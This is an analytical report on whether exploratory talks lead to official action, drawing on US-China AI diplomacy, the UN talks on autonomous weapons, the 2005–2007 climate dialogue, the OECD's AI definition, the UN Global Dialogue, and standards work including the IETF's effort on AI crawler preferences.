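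The talks took longer to arrange than Bessent had expected. He had suggested a start within four to eight weeks, but on 4 September Chen (2026) reported in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that the governments were still preparing for the first meeting devoted exclusively to AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) later described exchanges about AI during trade consultations. If these were the planned talks, they covered tariffs as well as AI.

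Xi visited Washington later that month, and both governments announced that they had established the dialogue and would create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their statements, presented side by side in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and promises the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese version promises it "in November". Neither statement defines an incident or specifies who would answer a call or what either government must disclose.

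The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology. In September, though, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

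Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also described the understanding more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. Under the narrower version, a drone could choose its own targets once a general had ordered the operation.

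This account comes from an interview Bessent gave to CNBC. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. It is also unclear whether the promised November exchange took place as a separate meeting of officials, since public accounts of Shenzhen focus on Trump and Xi. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

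### Did unofficial talks cause the official steps?

Most of the official steps resemble something that outsiders had already proposed. The table sets the main proposals beside other possible causes.

| Official step | Earlier unofficial proposal | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Years of expert discussion, with no clear first source | Existing US policy and a year of official diplomacy |
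| Official AI dialogue, May 2026 | Consensus text of October 2025 | Claude Mythos; the leaders' wish for results from a summit |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Venice statement of 2024; Chinese scholars' articles of May 2026 | Long experience with military hotlines; a growing number of AI incidents |
| Plan to exchange testing practices, November 2026 | Consensus text of October 2025 | Testing already under way in both countries; similar advice from many other people |

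The evidence that Track II talks influenced an official outcome is weakest for the nuclear statement. The US government committed itself in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keeping a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The *South China Morning Post* reported that Biden and Xi were expected to make a pledge on the subject in November 2023, a year before they did. In September 2024, officials at a summit in Seoul adopted a non-binding text with a similar principle. China attended the summit but did not sign the text, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). The idea was therefore in official documents well before Lima, though Xi's joint affirmation of it with Biden there was new.

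Even the Geneva meeting may deserve less credit than it gets. Concordia AI's newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* states that Geneva "produced" the later agreement, while CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) attributes it to "a year of grinding diplomacy". Both accounts could be right if Geneva was part of that year's diplomacy, but the order of events alone does not show that the meeting led to the agreement.

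The evidence that unofficial talks influenced official ones is stronger for testing. The October 2025 text called for official talks centred on evaluation methods, and 13 months later Secretary Bessent said he expected the official dialogue to exchange testing practices. He was speaking to the National Committee on US-China Relations, which had co-convened the unofficial meeting, so the meeting's proposals could plausibly have reached his staff. But by then many others had made the same suggestion, including Singer, as well as MacCarthy and Schonander. Guest and Williams had listed testing as a suitable subject in 2024. Because the idea was fairly obvious and so widely recommended, it is almost impossible to tell whose recommendation had an effect.

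The incident channel has a similar problem. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who works with the Brookings participants, called for ways to communicate about AI incidents two days before Trump and Xi met in May. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University made a similar proposal the same week. Their articles appeared four months before the governments announced a channel. But Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963, and the American and Chinese militaries already had a telephone link, so officials could easily have thought of another one without the scholars' suggestions.

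The people who carried these ideas into government are also hard to identify. Chhabra, who led the American delegation in Geneva, had earlier worked at Brookings and edited a book about China with Hass. Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, three months before Trump and Xi agreed to hold an official dialogue. Both could have passed on ideas from unofficial discussions, but a shared employer or a public speech does not show that they did. The evidence of such influence on the ABM Treaty is better because historians have had decades to interview the scientists and read the archives.

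Governments have not adopted some of the proposals. Their 2026 announcements contain no ban on cyberattacks against AI data centres, no limits on systems that improve themselves and no separate dialogue on loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes a private trip about loss of control. So far, governments have taken up the proposals that required the least of them. If they chose these proposals because they suited existing plans, as Spanish councils often did with residents' ideas, Track II gave them wording and reassurance but changed little.

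Most people who describe the benefits of these meetings also run them or take part in them. The podcast with Edelman and Hass comes from the institution that hosts their dialogue. Concordia AI promotes cooperation between China and the West on AI safety. Such organisations need funders and invitations, so they have reason to present an official step as a result of their work. Their accounts may still be accurate, and outsiders know less about what happened in the meetings. Edelman is fairly modest, saying that Track II can never claim more access than official talks and that it "hopefully" contributes better ideas.

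Participants may also misjudge what governments can do. Kimmel asked seven former US officials with experience of official talks with China, and six people involved in Track II or AI safety, to rate 12 possible topics for an official dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable. But the former officials gave only nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software a better than even chance of progress. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic.

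The survey covered 13 people, mostly Kimmel's own contacts, so it cannot show who is right. Former officials may be too pessimistic because they remember failed talks, and unofficial participants may be too optimistic because they spend their time with the people most willing to cooperate. If the second explanation is even partly true, agreement in a Track II meeting is a poor predictor of agreement between governments.

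Participants in unofficial talks in Beijing in October 2025 noted that the Chinese word *anquan* can mean both safety and security, an ambiguity that an official meeting could easily miss. American officials discussing AI security usually mean weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Kimmel warns that Chinese speakers may include protecting their own technology industry from foreign threats. Two delegations could therefore endorse "AI safety" while understanding it differently. Clarifying the term before anyone drafts a commitment is a modest but real benefit of unofficial talks, even without proof that Track II caused a summit.

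### An exchange or a negotiation

MacCarthy and Schonander want the new official dialogue to stay exploratory, without trying to reach decisions. American and Chinese government experts would meet regularly and share how they test models, reduce risks and keep systems under control. Neither side would trade concessions. The talks would not cover export controls, pressure on China to restrict open-source models, or Chinese access to American models. The two sides might eventually agree on red lines, once they had rebuilt some trust.

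Their plan follows an approach that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls parallel action, in which each country reduces its own risks for its own reasons and tells the other what it has learned. They cite the Lima statement as an example of what might emerge. Singer largely agrees about the starting point, but adds that companies should help governments decide which details are too sensitive to share. For instance, neither side should reveal how it gets models to disclose secret data or pass on specialised biological knowledge.

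Others think the dialogue should aim for commitments. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander criticise, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo proposes a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on cyber operations, biological risks, military escalation and the theft of models. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, wants red lines for AI in nuclear command systems because he considers a total ban unrealistic. Kimmel describes a more ambitious proposal, Plan A, under which countries would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029.

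The choice depends partly on which problem the talks are meant to solve. Both governments lose if terrorists obtain a dangerous model, so each has reason to use a better test once it learns of one. An exchange could work well in that case without promises. But if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, sharing test results won't give either government a reason to slow down. The Lima statement is a poor guide to this harder problem because each country already wanted to follow its principle. Only a commitment both sides can check would help, which MacCarthy and Schonander's dialogue would not attempt for some time.

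Demanding binding rules at the first meeting might end the meetings, and with them the exchange of information that both sides want. Chinese officials may see a proposal to limit AI development as an attempt to hold their country back, especially while American export controls tighten. Cai wrote that China would not accept a passive role in risk assessment systems that the United States alone had defined. Kimmel observes that China now appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind, and expects it to treat AI similarly.

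An endless exchange can also suit those who want no rules. Kimmel reports that China sceptics in Washington worry that long talks preserve the status quo, which is often what Beijing wants. Kimmel adds that the United States may equally want to talk and do nothing, either to fill out a summit statement or to delay binding rules. One safeguard would be a set date for deciding whether a subject is ready to move from the exchange to a separate negotiation. MacCarthy and Schonander's gradual approach has no such date, so either government could say indefinitely that trust was still too low.

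Even if negotiators reach an agreement, there might be no one able to carry it out. The Asia Society paper calls this the gap between expertise and authority. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has much of the government's expertise in testing advanced models, but companies submit their models voluntarily and CAISI cannot block a release. The Treasury leads the dialogue but has not traditionally had a major role in AI policy. In China, several ministries have a stake in AI, but no body has clear authority to assess the risks of the most advanced models. Technical experts may therefore be unable to require a test they agree on, and senior officials may not know which test to require.

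MacCarthy and Schonander recommend the obvious remedy of sending both kinds of people. They mention a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of its most senior leaders. His presence would give the talks authority but could also draw them back towards politics. Even the best delegation cannot protect a channel from wider tensions between the United States and China. China suspended several dialogues after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan in 2022. When the US defense secretary tried to use the military telephone link during the spy balloon crisis of 2023, the Chinese side did not connect the call. The new incident channel could fail in the same way during the kind of emergency the two governments created it for.

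## Official forums with no mandate to negotiate

The United States and China have yet to decide whether their AI dialogue will remain an exchange or become a negotiation. In larger official bodies, governments usually settle this question in writing before the first meeting, and some agree to attend only if there will be no negotiating. The UN talks on autonomous weapons have continued under similar terms since 2014. A UN climate dialogue and an expert group at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each finished in under two years, and after each one governments acted on the subject it had discussed. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance has met only once.

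### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty whose parties restrict particular weapons by adding protocols. Since 2014 they have discussed weapons that can select and attack targets without a human operator. They have changed the mandate for these talks several times, usually broadening it slightly.

| Decided in | Key words of the mandate | What the talks produced |
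|---|---|---|
| 2013 | "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" | Informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016 |
| 2016 | "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options" | Eleven guiding principles, in 2019 |
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" | Agreed conclusions in 2023, including that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war |
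| 2023 | "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" | A draft text, and a report agreed in September 2026 |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Work due to continue until 2028 |

The 2023 mandate, reprinted in the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025), required a group of government experts to work out these elements "without prejudging its nature". A state could therefore help write a rule without accepting that it would ever be binding. The group met for ten days a year and had to report to the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026.

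The main military powers stayed in the talks because the talks committed nobody. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all accepted the 2019 principles, under which the laws of war apply to these weapons and humans remain responsible for using them. The talks also gave supporters of a treaty a specific draft to support, known as the rolling text because the chair revised it as discussions went on. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2025) counted 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of this text in September 2025. By the following August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, including 66 CCW parties, just over half of all parties to the convention. Nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a ban at the Review Conference, according to the report that Ziegler reproduces. Recent wars may explain some of this growth in support, but so many governments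 probably could not have backed the same draft without years of work on it.

Under the CCW's consensus rule, however, any one party can block a decision. The expert group's chair says in a United Nations transcript that the group did adopt its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister called this an important step, but The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners accused leading countries of stalling.

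Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, then tried to move from the report to negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, describes Schialer's plan for 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries had wanted a faster timetable, with 25 days of talks and a draft in 2027.

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) recounts what happened to the plan at the Review Conference. Løvold writes for the nongovernmental organisation Lex International and is openly critical of the outcome. On Monday 16 November Russia blocked the agenda. By Thursday evening delegates had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. During Friday night the treaty's supporters gave up the word "protocol" and settled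 for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text on the screen still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions, but by half past three both had been removed. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold holds both Russia and the United States responsible, and the report that Ziegler reproduces also lists the United States among the opponents of a specific mandate.

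The conference extended the experts' work to 2028. It left them to recommend whether the document should have legal force, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Switzerland's foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward", while campaigners called it the lowest common denominator.

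The Swiss view has some merit. The experts may now draft a whole instrument, whereas before they could only list its elements. The verb "elaborate" doesn't rule out a treaty either. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which the Assembly adopted in 2024. But that mandate specified a convention from the start, and the Assembly could decide by vote. In Geneva the legal status of the text is undecided, and Russia or the United States can still block it at the end.

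The states that gained most from the ban on negotiating were those already developing these weapons. They could take part and shape the wording while building what they liked, as game theorists would expect of a party that prefers the status quo. Negotiation might not have stopped them, since no state has to join a treaty.

Supporters of a ban can also leave the CCW. After it failed to produce strong enough rules on landmines and later on cluster munitions, groups of willing states concluded their own treaties in 1997 and 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A large majority already exists outside the CCW on autonomous weapons, since 163 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject in October 2026. If those countries negotiated elsewhere, they would get binding rules sooner, but probably without the countries whose weapons worry them most.

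### The climate dialogue of 2005 to 2007

In 2005 the parties to the UN climate convention wanted to discuss what should follow the Kyoto Protocol, whose emissions targets ran only to the end of 2012. The United States had rejected the protocol. At the parties' Montreal conference that December, the chief US negotiator, Harlan Watson, walked out of a late-night session because he thought a proposed dialogue was really a negotiation.

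The final decision met this objection by describing the dialogue as "an open and non-binding exchange of views, information and ideas" that "will not open any negotiations leading to new commitments". The United States accepted the decision. Large developing countries, which had no emissions targets under Kyoto and did not want any, also had reason to welcome the restriction.

The parties limited the dialogue to four workshops. Two facilitators, one from Australia and one from South Africa, ran them and had to report to the conferences of 2006 and 2007. Restricting the dialogue to workshops seems to have encouraged developing countries to present their own ideas. At the second workshop, in Nairobi, Brazil presented a scheme to reward countries that reduced deforestation, and South Africa argued for crediting development policies that also cut emissions. In a negotiation on targets, richer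 countries might have treated either idea as an opening offer.

The dialogue ended on schedule, and at their conference in Bali in December 2007 the parties launched a two-year process to reach "an agreed outcome" by the end of 2009. On the final day, the US delegation objected to a change that developing countries wanted in the text. Other delegates booed, and the representative of Papua New Guinea told the Americans to lead or get out of the way. The US delegation then dropped its objection.

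Both ideas from Nairobi have counterparts in the Bali Action Plan, which covers incentives to reduce deforestation and "nationally appropriate" action by developing countries. The dialogue was only partly responsible. Papua New Guinea and Costa Rica had put deforestation on the formal agenda in 2005, before the workshops began. In 2007 a major scientific assessment had made the case for action harder to dispute. Governments also needed a deal by about 2009 if their parliaments were to ratify it before the Kyoto targets expired. The United States might have accepted negotiations without the workshops, but they at least gave its officials two years of discussion without a walkout and a list of subjects that all the parties had already discussed.

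The Bali wording was almost as vague as the wording agreed in Geneva in 2026, and did not specify that the outcome would be a treaty. The process missed its deadline at Copenhagen in 2009, where the conference only "took note" of a political accord, and governments did not conclude a new climate treaty until Paris in 2015. The dialogue of 2005 to 2007 was therefore productive in a limited sense, because it led promptly to a negotiation, but that negotiation went badly for years.

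### The OECD's expert group

In 2018 the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy, which consists of government officials, set up an expert group to "scope principles to foster trust in and adoption of AI". The group could propose principles but not adopt them. It had more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019.

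The committee drafted a recommendation from the group's proposal in March 2019, and the OECD's ministers adopted it on 22 May, eight months after the experts first met. Six non-members joined the OECD's 36 member states in endorsing it. In June the G20, which includes China and Russia, adopted principles drawn from the OECD's text. An OECD recommendation is not legally binding, but governments that endorse one are expected to try to follow it.

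Because the group had no power to commit anyone, it could include company staff and union officials alongside civil servants, which would have been awkward in a rule-making body. It could also define "AI system" before anyone knew which laws would depend on the definition. The experts described an AI system as a machine-based system that can, "for a given set of human-defined objectives", make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Anyone can compare the text of each later law that used this definition with the original.

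The United States copied the central sentence almost word for word into its National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act used some of the OECD's phrasing but defined AI mainly by a list of programming techniques in an annex. The EU's member governments removed that list from their version in December 2022, and the European Parliament did the same in June 2023. That November the OECD revised its definition to cover systems that infer "how to generate outputs" from their inputs, for objectives that may be explicit or implicit. The final Act of 2024 follows the revised definition closely, as does the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which opened for signature the same year. California's 2025 law on transparency for advanced models also uses the phrase about inferring from inputs.

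This is the clearest case of downstream influence in the four processes. The wording about inferring how to generate outputs was missing from the Commission's draft, appeared in the OECD's revised text and then became law. A recital in the Act also refers to alignment with the work of international organisations. But the original expert group deserves only part of the credit, because officials and a later set of experts wrote the 2023 revision. They knew that the EU was waiting for it, so the EU also influenced the OECD's text.

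A shared definition was an easy subject because agreeing on one is mainly a coordination problem, the kind that talk should solve according to game theory. A definition decides which systems a law covers, but not what their developers must do. The 2019 principles are much vaguer about what developers should do. They call for AI that is robust, secure and safe throughout its life, but include no test for whether a system qualifies. Companies therefore gained a common vocabulary without taking on new duties, while OECD governments got their wording into circulation before anyone else had an established alternative.

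### The UN Global Dialogue and its scientific panel

Governments spent about eight months negotiating the terms of the UN's Global Dialogue, which they set up as "a platform to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned", with no mandate to negotiate. They also excluded military AI from it. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) notes that the draft first stated this limit explicitly in June 2025. Governments therefore cannot move the discussion of autonomous weapons to the Dialogue if the CCW talks in Geneva fail.

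The same resolution created a scientific panel of 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The panel's annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

These limits made the forum easy to accept. The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, and the United States, which has generally resisted global rules on AI, sent a White House adviser to speak in Geneva. All 193 UN members were invited to the forum, which Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, describe as the first AI forum where all of them sat at the same table. CADE counts delegations from only 163 countries, but this was still a far wider group than the OECD's.

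A meeting of that size is a poor setting for candor. In January 2026 the Center on International Cooperation warned in its *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* against letting the first session become "two days of scripted national statements". Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion held two weeks after the session, in which some participants found that the exchanges in Geneva had remained abstract. The written consultation, which drew over 1,500 submissions in six months, may have been more informative. Governments were the only group whose top priority was building countries' capacity to use and govern AI, while most other groups put safety first.

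Readers can also check the two co-chairs' later report against the published statements. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the co-chairs' four areas of "emerging convergence": AI's promise and its wider effects, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and international cooperation. Yet the legal scholars writing for EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement by the Group of 77 and China, the largest bloc of developing countries, or in those of Japan and Türkiye. The EU, Australia and Uruguay did refer to human rights law. A delegation can leave a subject out of a short speech without opposing it, but such an omission is weak evidence of convergence. Because there was no vote and no agreed text, no delegation had to object to the co-chairs' description.

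News reports can overstate the results further. *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, states in its first line that the Dialogue itself "called for" a global governance system. Individual speakers did call for one, but the Dialogue had no power to make such calls.

Developing countries probably gained the most from the first session. Several participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the session was these governments' first real chance to shape global AI governance. The scholars at EJIL: Talk! think access to the technology is the subject most likely to lead to commitments. Groups that wanted firm limits on AI gained much less, since none of the four areas of convergence contains a ban. They had asked for the co-chairs' summary to include bans on biometric mass surveillance,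 social scoring and AI that worsens biological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

The panel presented its first report in Geneva after only three months' work. It found that methods for controlling AI agents lag behind what the agents can do, and that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, then declined to recommend any policy because they feared this would politicise the evidence. That is a sensible way to keep 193 governments listening, but it leaves the panel unable to prescribe anything, and the arrangement's other body has no power to make decisions.

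New co-chairs are preparing the Dialogue's second session, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The common understandings they are to negotiate will go to a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that first promised the Dialogue. Tanner and colleagues expect this review to coincide with the Dialogue's session in May 2027, but the UN General Assembly assigned it to its own eighty-second session, which opens that September. The Assembly "may" then decide whether the Dialogue and the panel continue. It has not promised to act on the understandings, and no third meeting of the Dialogue is planned.

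### Deadlines, recipients and vetoes

The outcomes may have differed because talk-only forums work when they have a fixed end date and a named body that must take up the results. The climate dialogue and the OECD group had both, while the Global Dialogue has a weaker version of each.

| Process | End date | Body that received the results | What that body did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 mandate | Review Conference, November 2026 | CCW Review Conference | Extended the talks to 2028 and left the legal status open |
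| Climate dialogue | Four workshops, with a final report in December 2007 | Conference of the parties | Opened negotiations with a deadline of 2009 |
| OECD expert group | Proposal due in time for a 2019 recommendation | Digital policy committee, then the OECD's ministers | Adopted principles in May 2019 |
| UN Global Dialogue | Second session in May 2027; the Assembly may decide on a continuation | Review of the Global Digital Compact | Not yet known |

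The weapons talks are an exception. They too had a date and a named recipient, and the Review Conference met on time and had the experts' report. But a date guarantees only that somebody will have to make a decision, which may be to keep talking. The CCW was also functioning poorly. Its regional groups had struggled to find anyone to chair the parties' annual meeting in 2025, and that meeting lasted 31 minutes, with no general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks.

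The consensus rule does not fully explain the delay, because the climate convention and the OECD also normally decide by consensus. Even within the CCW, consensus has not always meant delay. In December 2001 its parties set up a group to discuss unexploded shells and bombs left after wars. A year later they let the group negotiate, and in November 2003 they adopted a binding protocol. Its main duties concerned clearing up after a war and were heavily qualified, so it threatened no major weapons programme.

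The consequences for objectors if nothing is agreed may matter more, since a deadline puts pressure on a government only if it would be worse off when the deadline passes. The United States would have been blamed for wrecking the talks at Bali, when the Kyoto targets were due to expire and the other countries were ready to continue. An OECD member that blocked the 2019 principles would have annoyed its allies without avoiding any legal duty. In Geneva, Russia lost nothing by refusing the word "negotiate", because without an agreement it remained free to develop its weapons.

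Four cases can suggest this but can't establish it. They differ in subject, membership, stakes and legal force, and any of these differences might explain the results. Firm deadlines may also result from agreement rather than cause it. Governments that already expect to adopt something, as the OECD's members probably did in 2018, have little reason to resist a firm timetable, while those that intend to block it will insist on softer terms. The experts on autonomous weapons, for example, were to finish "preferably before the end of 2025", and took until the following September.

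One advantage of the General Assembly over the CCW is that it can decide by vote. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade in March 2013, the treaty's supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week. States could also use a vote to adopt common understandings on civilian AI, or to open negotiations on a single subject, such as incident reporting. A vote would not bind the countries that lost it, which could include both the United States and China, where most advanced AI is built.

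## How standards bodies separate early discussion from formal approval

Standards bodies date and publish most of their drafts, so delay is much easier to measure in their work than in diplomacy.

### One standard from request to law

prEN 18286 is a draft European standard on quality management for companies that supply AI systems. It is one of a set of standards that the European Commission requested in 2023 to support the EU's AI Act. CEN and CENELEC, two standards organisations whose members are national standards bodies, gave the work to a joint committee called JTC 21. Such a standard normally passes through seven stages.

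| Stage | What happens | What commitment it brings |
|---|---|---|
| Early discussion | Experts ask whether a standard is needed | None |
| Work item | The committee adopts a project with a title and scope | National bodies may not publish a conflicting standard in the meantime |
| Draft | Experts in a working group write the text | None for their employers or countries |
| Public enquiry | National bodies collect comments and vote | Each country takes a position on the text |
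| Formal vote | National bodies accept or reject the final text | If it passes, all of them must adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards |
| Publication | Companies can buy and use the standard | None, unless a contract requires it |
| Citation in law | The Commission reviews the standard and cites it in the EU's official journal | Companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law |

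The first real constraint therefore comes before drafting begins, because whoever shapes the work item decides what the experts may later debate.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has no formal members and holds no ballots. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) describes its procedure. People who see a problem can ask to form a working group, but the Internet Engineering Steering Group, a board of about 20 experienced participants, must approve it. Anyone can then submit a draft, which expires after six months unless somebody revises it. The group's chair decides whether a draft has "rough consensus", meaning the support of well over half the active participants. After a last call for comments within the group, the board reviews the text and issues another last call to the whole IETF. The published standard is voluntary,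 but a company usually has to follow it if all its competitors do.

### Early meetings and patents

Patent rules are a good guide to how free early discussion is. A company whose patent covers part of a standard may be able to charge everyone who uses the standard, so standards bodies impose duties on participants, some of which apply long before formal work begins. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, goes furthest in imposing these duties.

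| Body | Exploratory stage | What it can produce | Patent duty at that stage | Patent duty in formal work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Open meeting before a group has a charter | A proposed charter, or nothing | Contributors must disclose relevant patents that they know they or their employers hold | The same, with no duty to license |
| W3C | Community group, free and open to anyone | A report that is not a W3C standard | A free licence for whatever a participant contributes | A free licence for every patent the standard needs, unless the holder excludes it in time |
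| CEN and ISO | Workshop open to interested parties | A workshop agreement, which participants approve without a national vote | Participants should point out known patents, and holders say whether they will license them | Much the same |

At the IETF, the duty to disclose relevant patents starts with a person's first contribution, even at a meeting to decide whether to form a working group. Chairs regularly remind participants of the rules, as in the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026). The duty stops engineers from steering the group towards an idea that their employer has quietly patented, but it may also persuade a cautious company to keep its engineers silent.

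At the W3C, a company can join early discussions with little commitment and decline to join later stages that require more. Publishers used a W3C community group to specify a way to reserve their rights against text and data mining. The group finished the specification in 2024, but it remains a community report, not a W3C standard.

Workshop agreements at CEN and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are only partly exploratory. The people who discuss an agreement also approve it, and companies can use it as a specification as soon as it is published. An agreement is quicker to produce than a full standard because national bodies don't vote on it, but for the same reason they don't have to withdraw their own conflicting standards.

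### The workshop on AI crawlers

Website owners have long used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that copy web pages automatically, which pages to leave alone. This worked for search engines, which send visitors to the sites they copy. AI companies also use crawlers to gather text for training models, but a trained model may not send visitors back. Each company treated the file differently, so a publisher who wanted to refuse had to study every company's rules and watch for new companies.

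In September 2024 the Internet Architecture Board, a sister body of the IETF that considers the internet's long-term design, held a two-day workshop on the problem in Washington. *IAB AI-CONTROL Workshop Report* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) lists participants from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, publishers such as the BBC and the Financial Times, and civil society groups. The organisers published most of the participants' written submissions, then held the discussion under the Chatham House Rule. This resembles the combination of signed evidence and private discussion that the Fed's experience made plausible.

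Some of the remarks were frank. One participant said, "Robots.txt is broken and we broke it." Someone from an AI company seemed untroubled by sites opting out, because "there are plenty of tokens available" for training (tokens are the words and word fragments a model learns from). A company lobbying against strict opt-out rules would probably not want that comment attributed to it.

The participants quickly agreed that the existing confusion helped neither publishers nor AI companies. They couldn't settle the exact vocabulary that sites should use to state their preferences, but most thought a complex one was unlikely to succeed. They identified four tasks for the IETF:

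- attaching preferences to a website, through robots.txt or something similar
- embedding preferences in formats that the IETF controls
- defining a small common vocabulary
- deciding how to combine preferences found in different places.

They also broadly agreed to leave out enforcement, registries of works, methods for identifying crawlers and content owners, and audits, at least to begin with.

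The IETF proposed a working group on 19 November, and its *WG Review* (2024) invited comments on a draft charter until 15 December. The group began work on 7 January 2025, less than four months after the workshop. Its charter, in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, covers the same four tasks and excludes almost exactly the same four subjects.

This is strong evidence that the workshop influenced the working group's agenda. Mark Nottingham and Suresh Krishnan carried the ideas across, since they attended the workshop, wrote its report and chair the working group. However, the final report came out 15 months after the charter, so hindsight may have slightly shaped the report's list of tasks.

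The exclusions probably made it possible to agree on a charter in weeks, but they also ruled out audits. Nottingham and Krishnan report that the cause of distrust participants mentioned most was the lack of any way to check whether AI companies obeyed publishers' preferences, which audits would have directly addressed. Leaving audits out suited the companies that would have been audited, but outsiders can't tell who argued for it because their report names no speakers.

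### The disputes over wording

The hardest disagreement was about what happens after training. A chatbot answering a question, a step engineers call inference, may fetch and summarise a web page, so the reader never visits the site. The workshop had already identified this as perhaps its most significant problem, because a site states its preferences when a crawler visits, but a company may use the material much later and for several purposes.

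The charter gave the group until the end of August 2025 to finish its drafts. A small design team met in London that summer. Paul Keller of Open Future, a European research organisation, co-edits the vocabulary. Open Future (2026) reports that the team seemed close to consensus overall but that two positions on inference "proved to be irreconcilable". The editors still kept a broad category for inference. In July the full group still hoped for something "good enough to be shipped quickly", according to the IETF's *AI Preferences* minutes. But it failed to reach consensus in its last call, and in September the IETF moved both deadlines to August 2026.

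The group then began to define categories by what an AI system produces instead of what goes into it, starting at a meeting in Zurich in October 2025, according to Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025). A small drafting group could not agree whether the categories should include output delivered to other software. Open Future reports that the same arguments came up again when the full group took up the draft. An AI-generated summary of the November session, published by the IETF (2025), described the group as "back to square one".

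The IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2026) records a dispute in March over how the definition of "AI training" should deal with fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a model to a narrower use. By then the group had already removed many of the contentious terms. Nottingham told participants, in minutes from the IETF (2026), that they made progress at special meetings but little between them. EDRLab, a digital publishing organisation that takes part, describes one likely reason: people discuss the drafts by email, on the software site GitHub and in chat at the same time, and anyone can enter a thread and build support for an alternative.

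*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) reduced the vocabulary to two categories in August 2026. One is training a model that generates synthetic content. The other is search, which must link to the original source and does not include writing summaries. A site can allow or disallow each, and if two statements conflict, the stricter one applies. AI companies can decide whether to follow a preference. The document is a draft, and it opens with a warning that its contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS". The group took more than a year and a half to arrive at the sort of simple vocabulary that the workshop had recommended.

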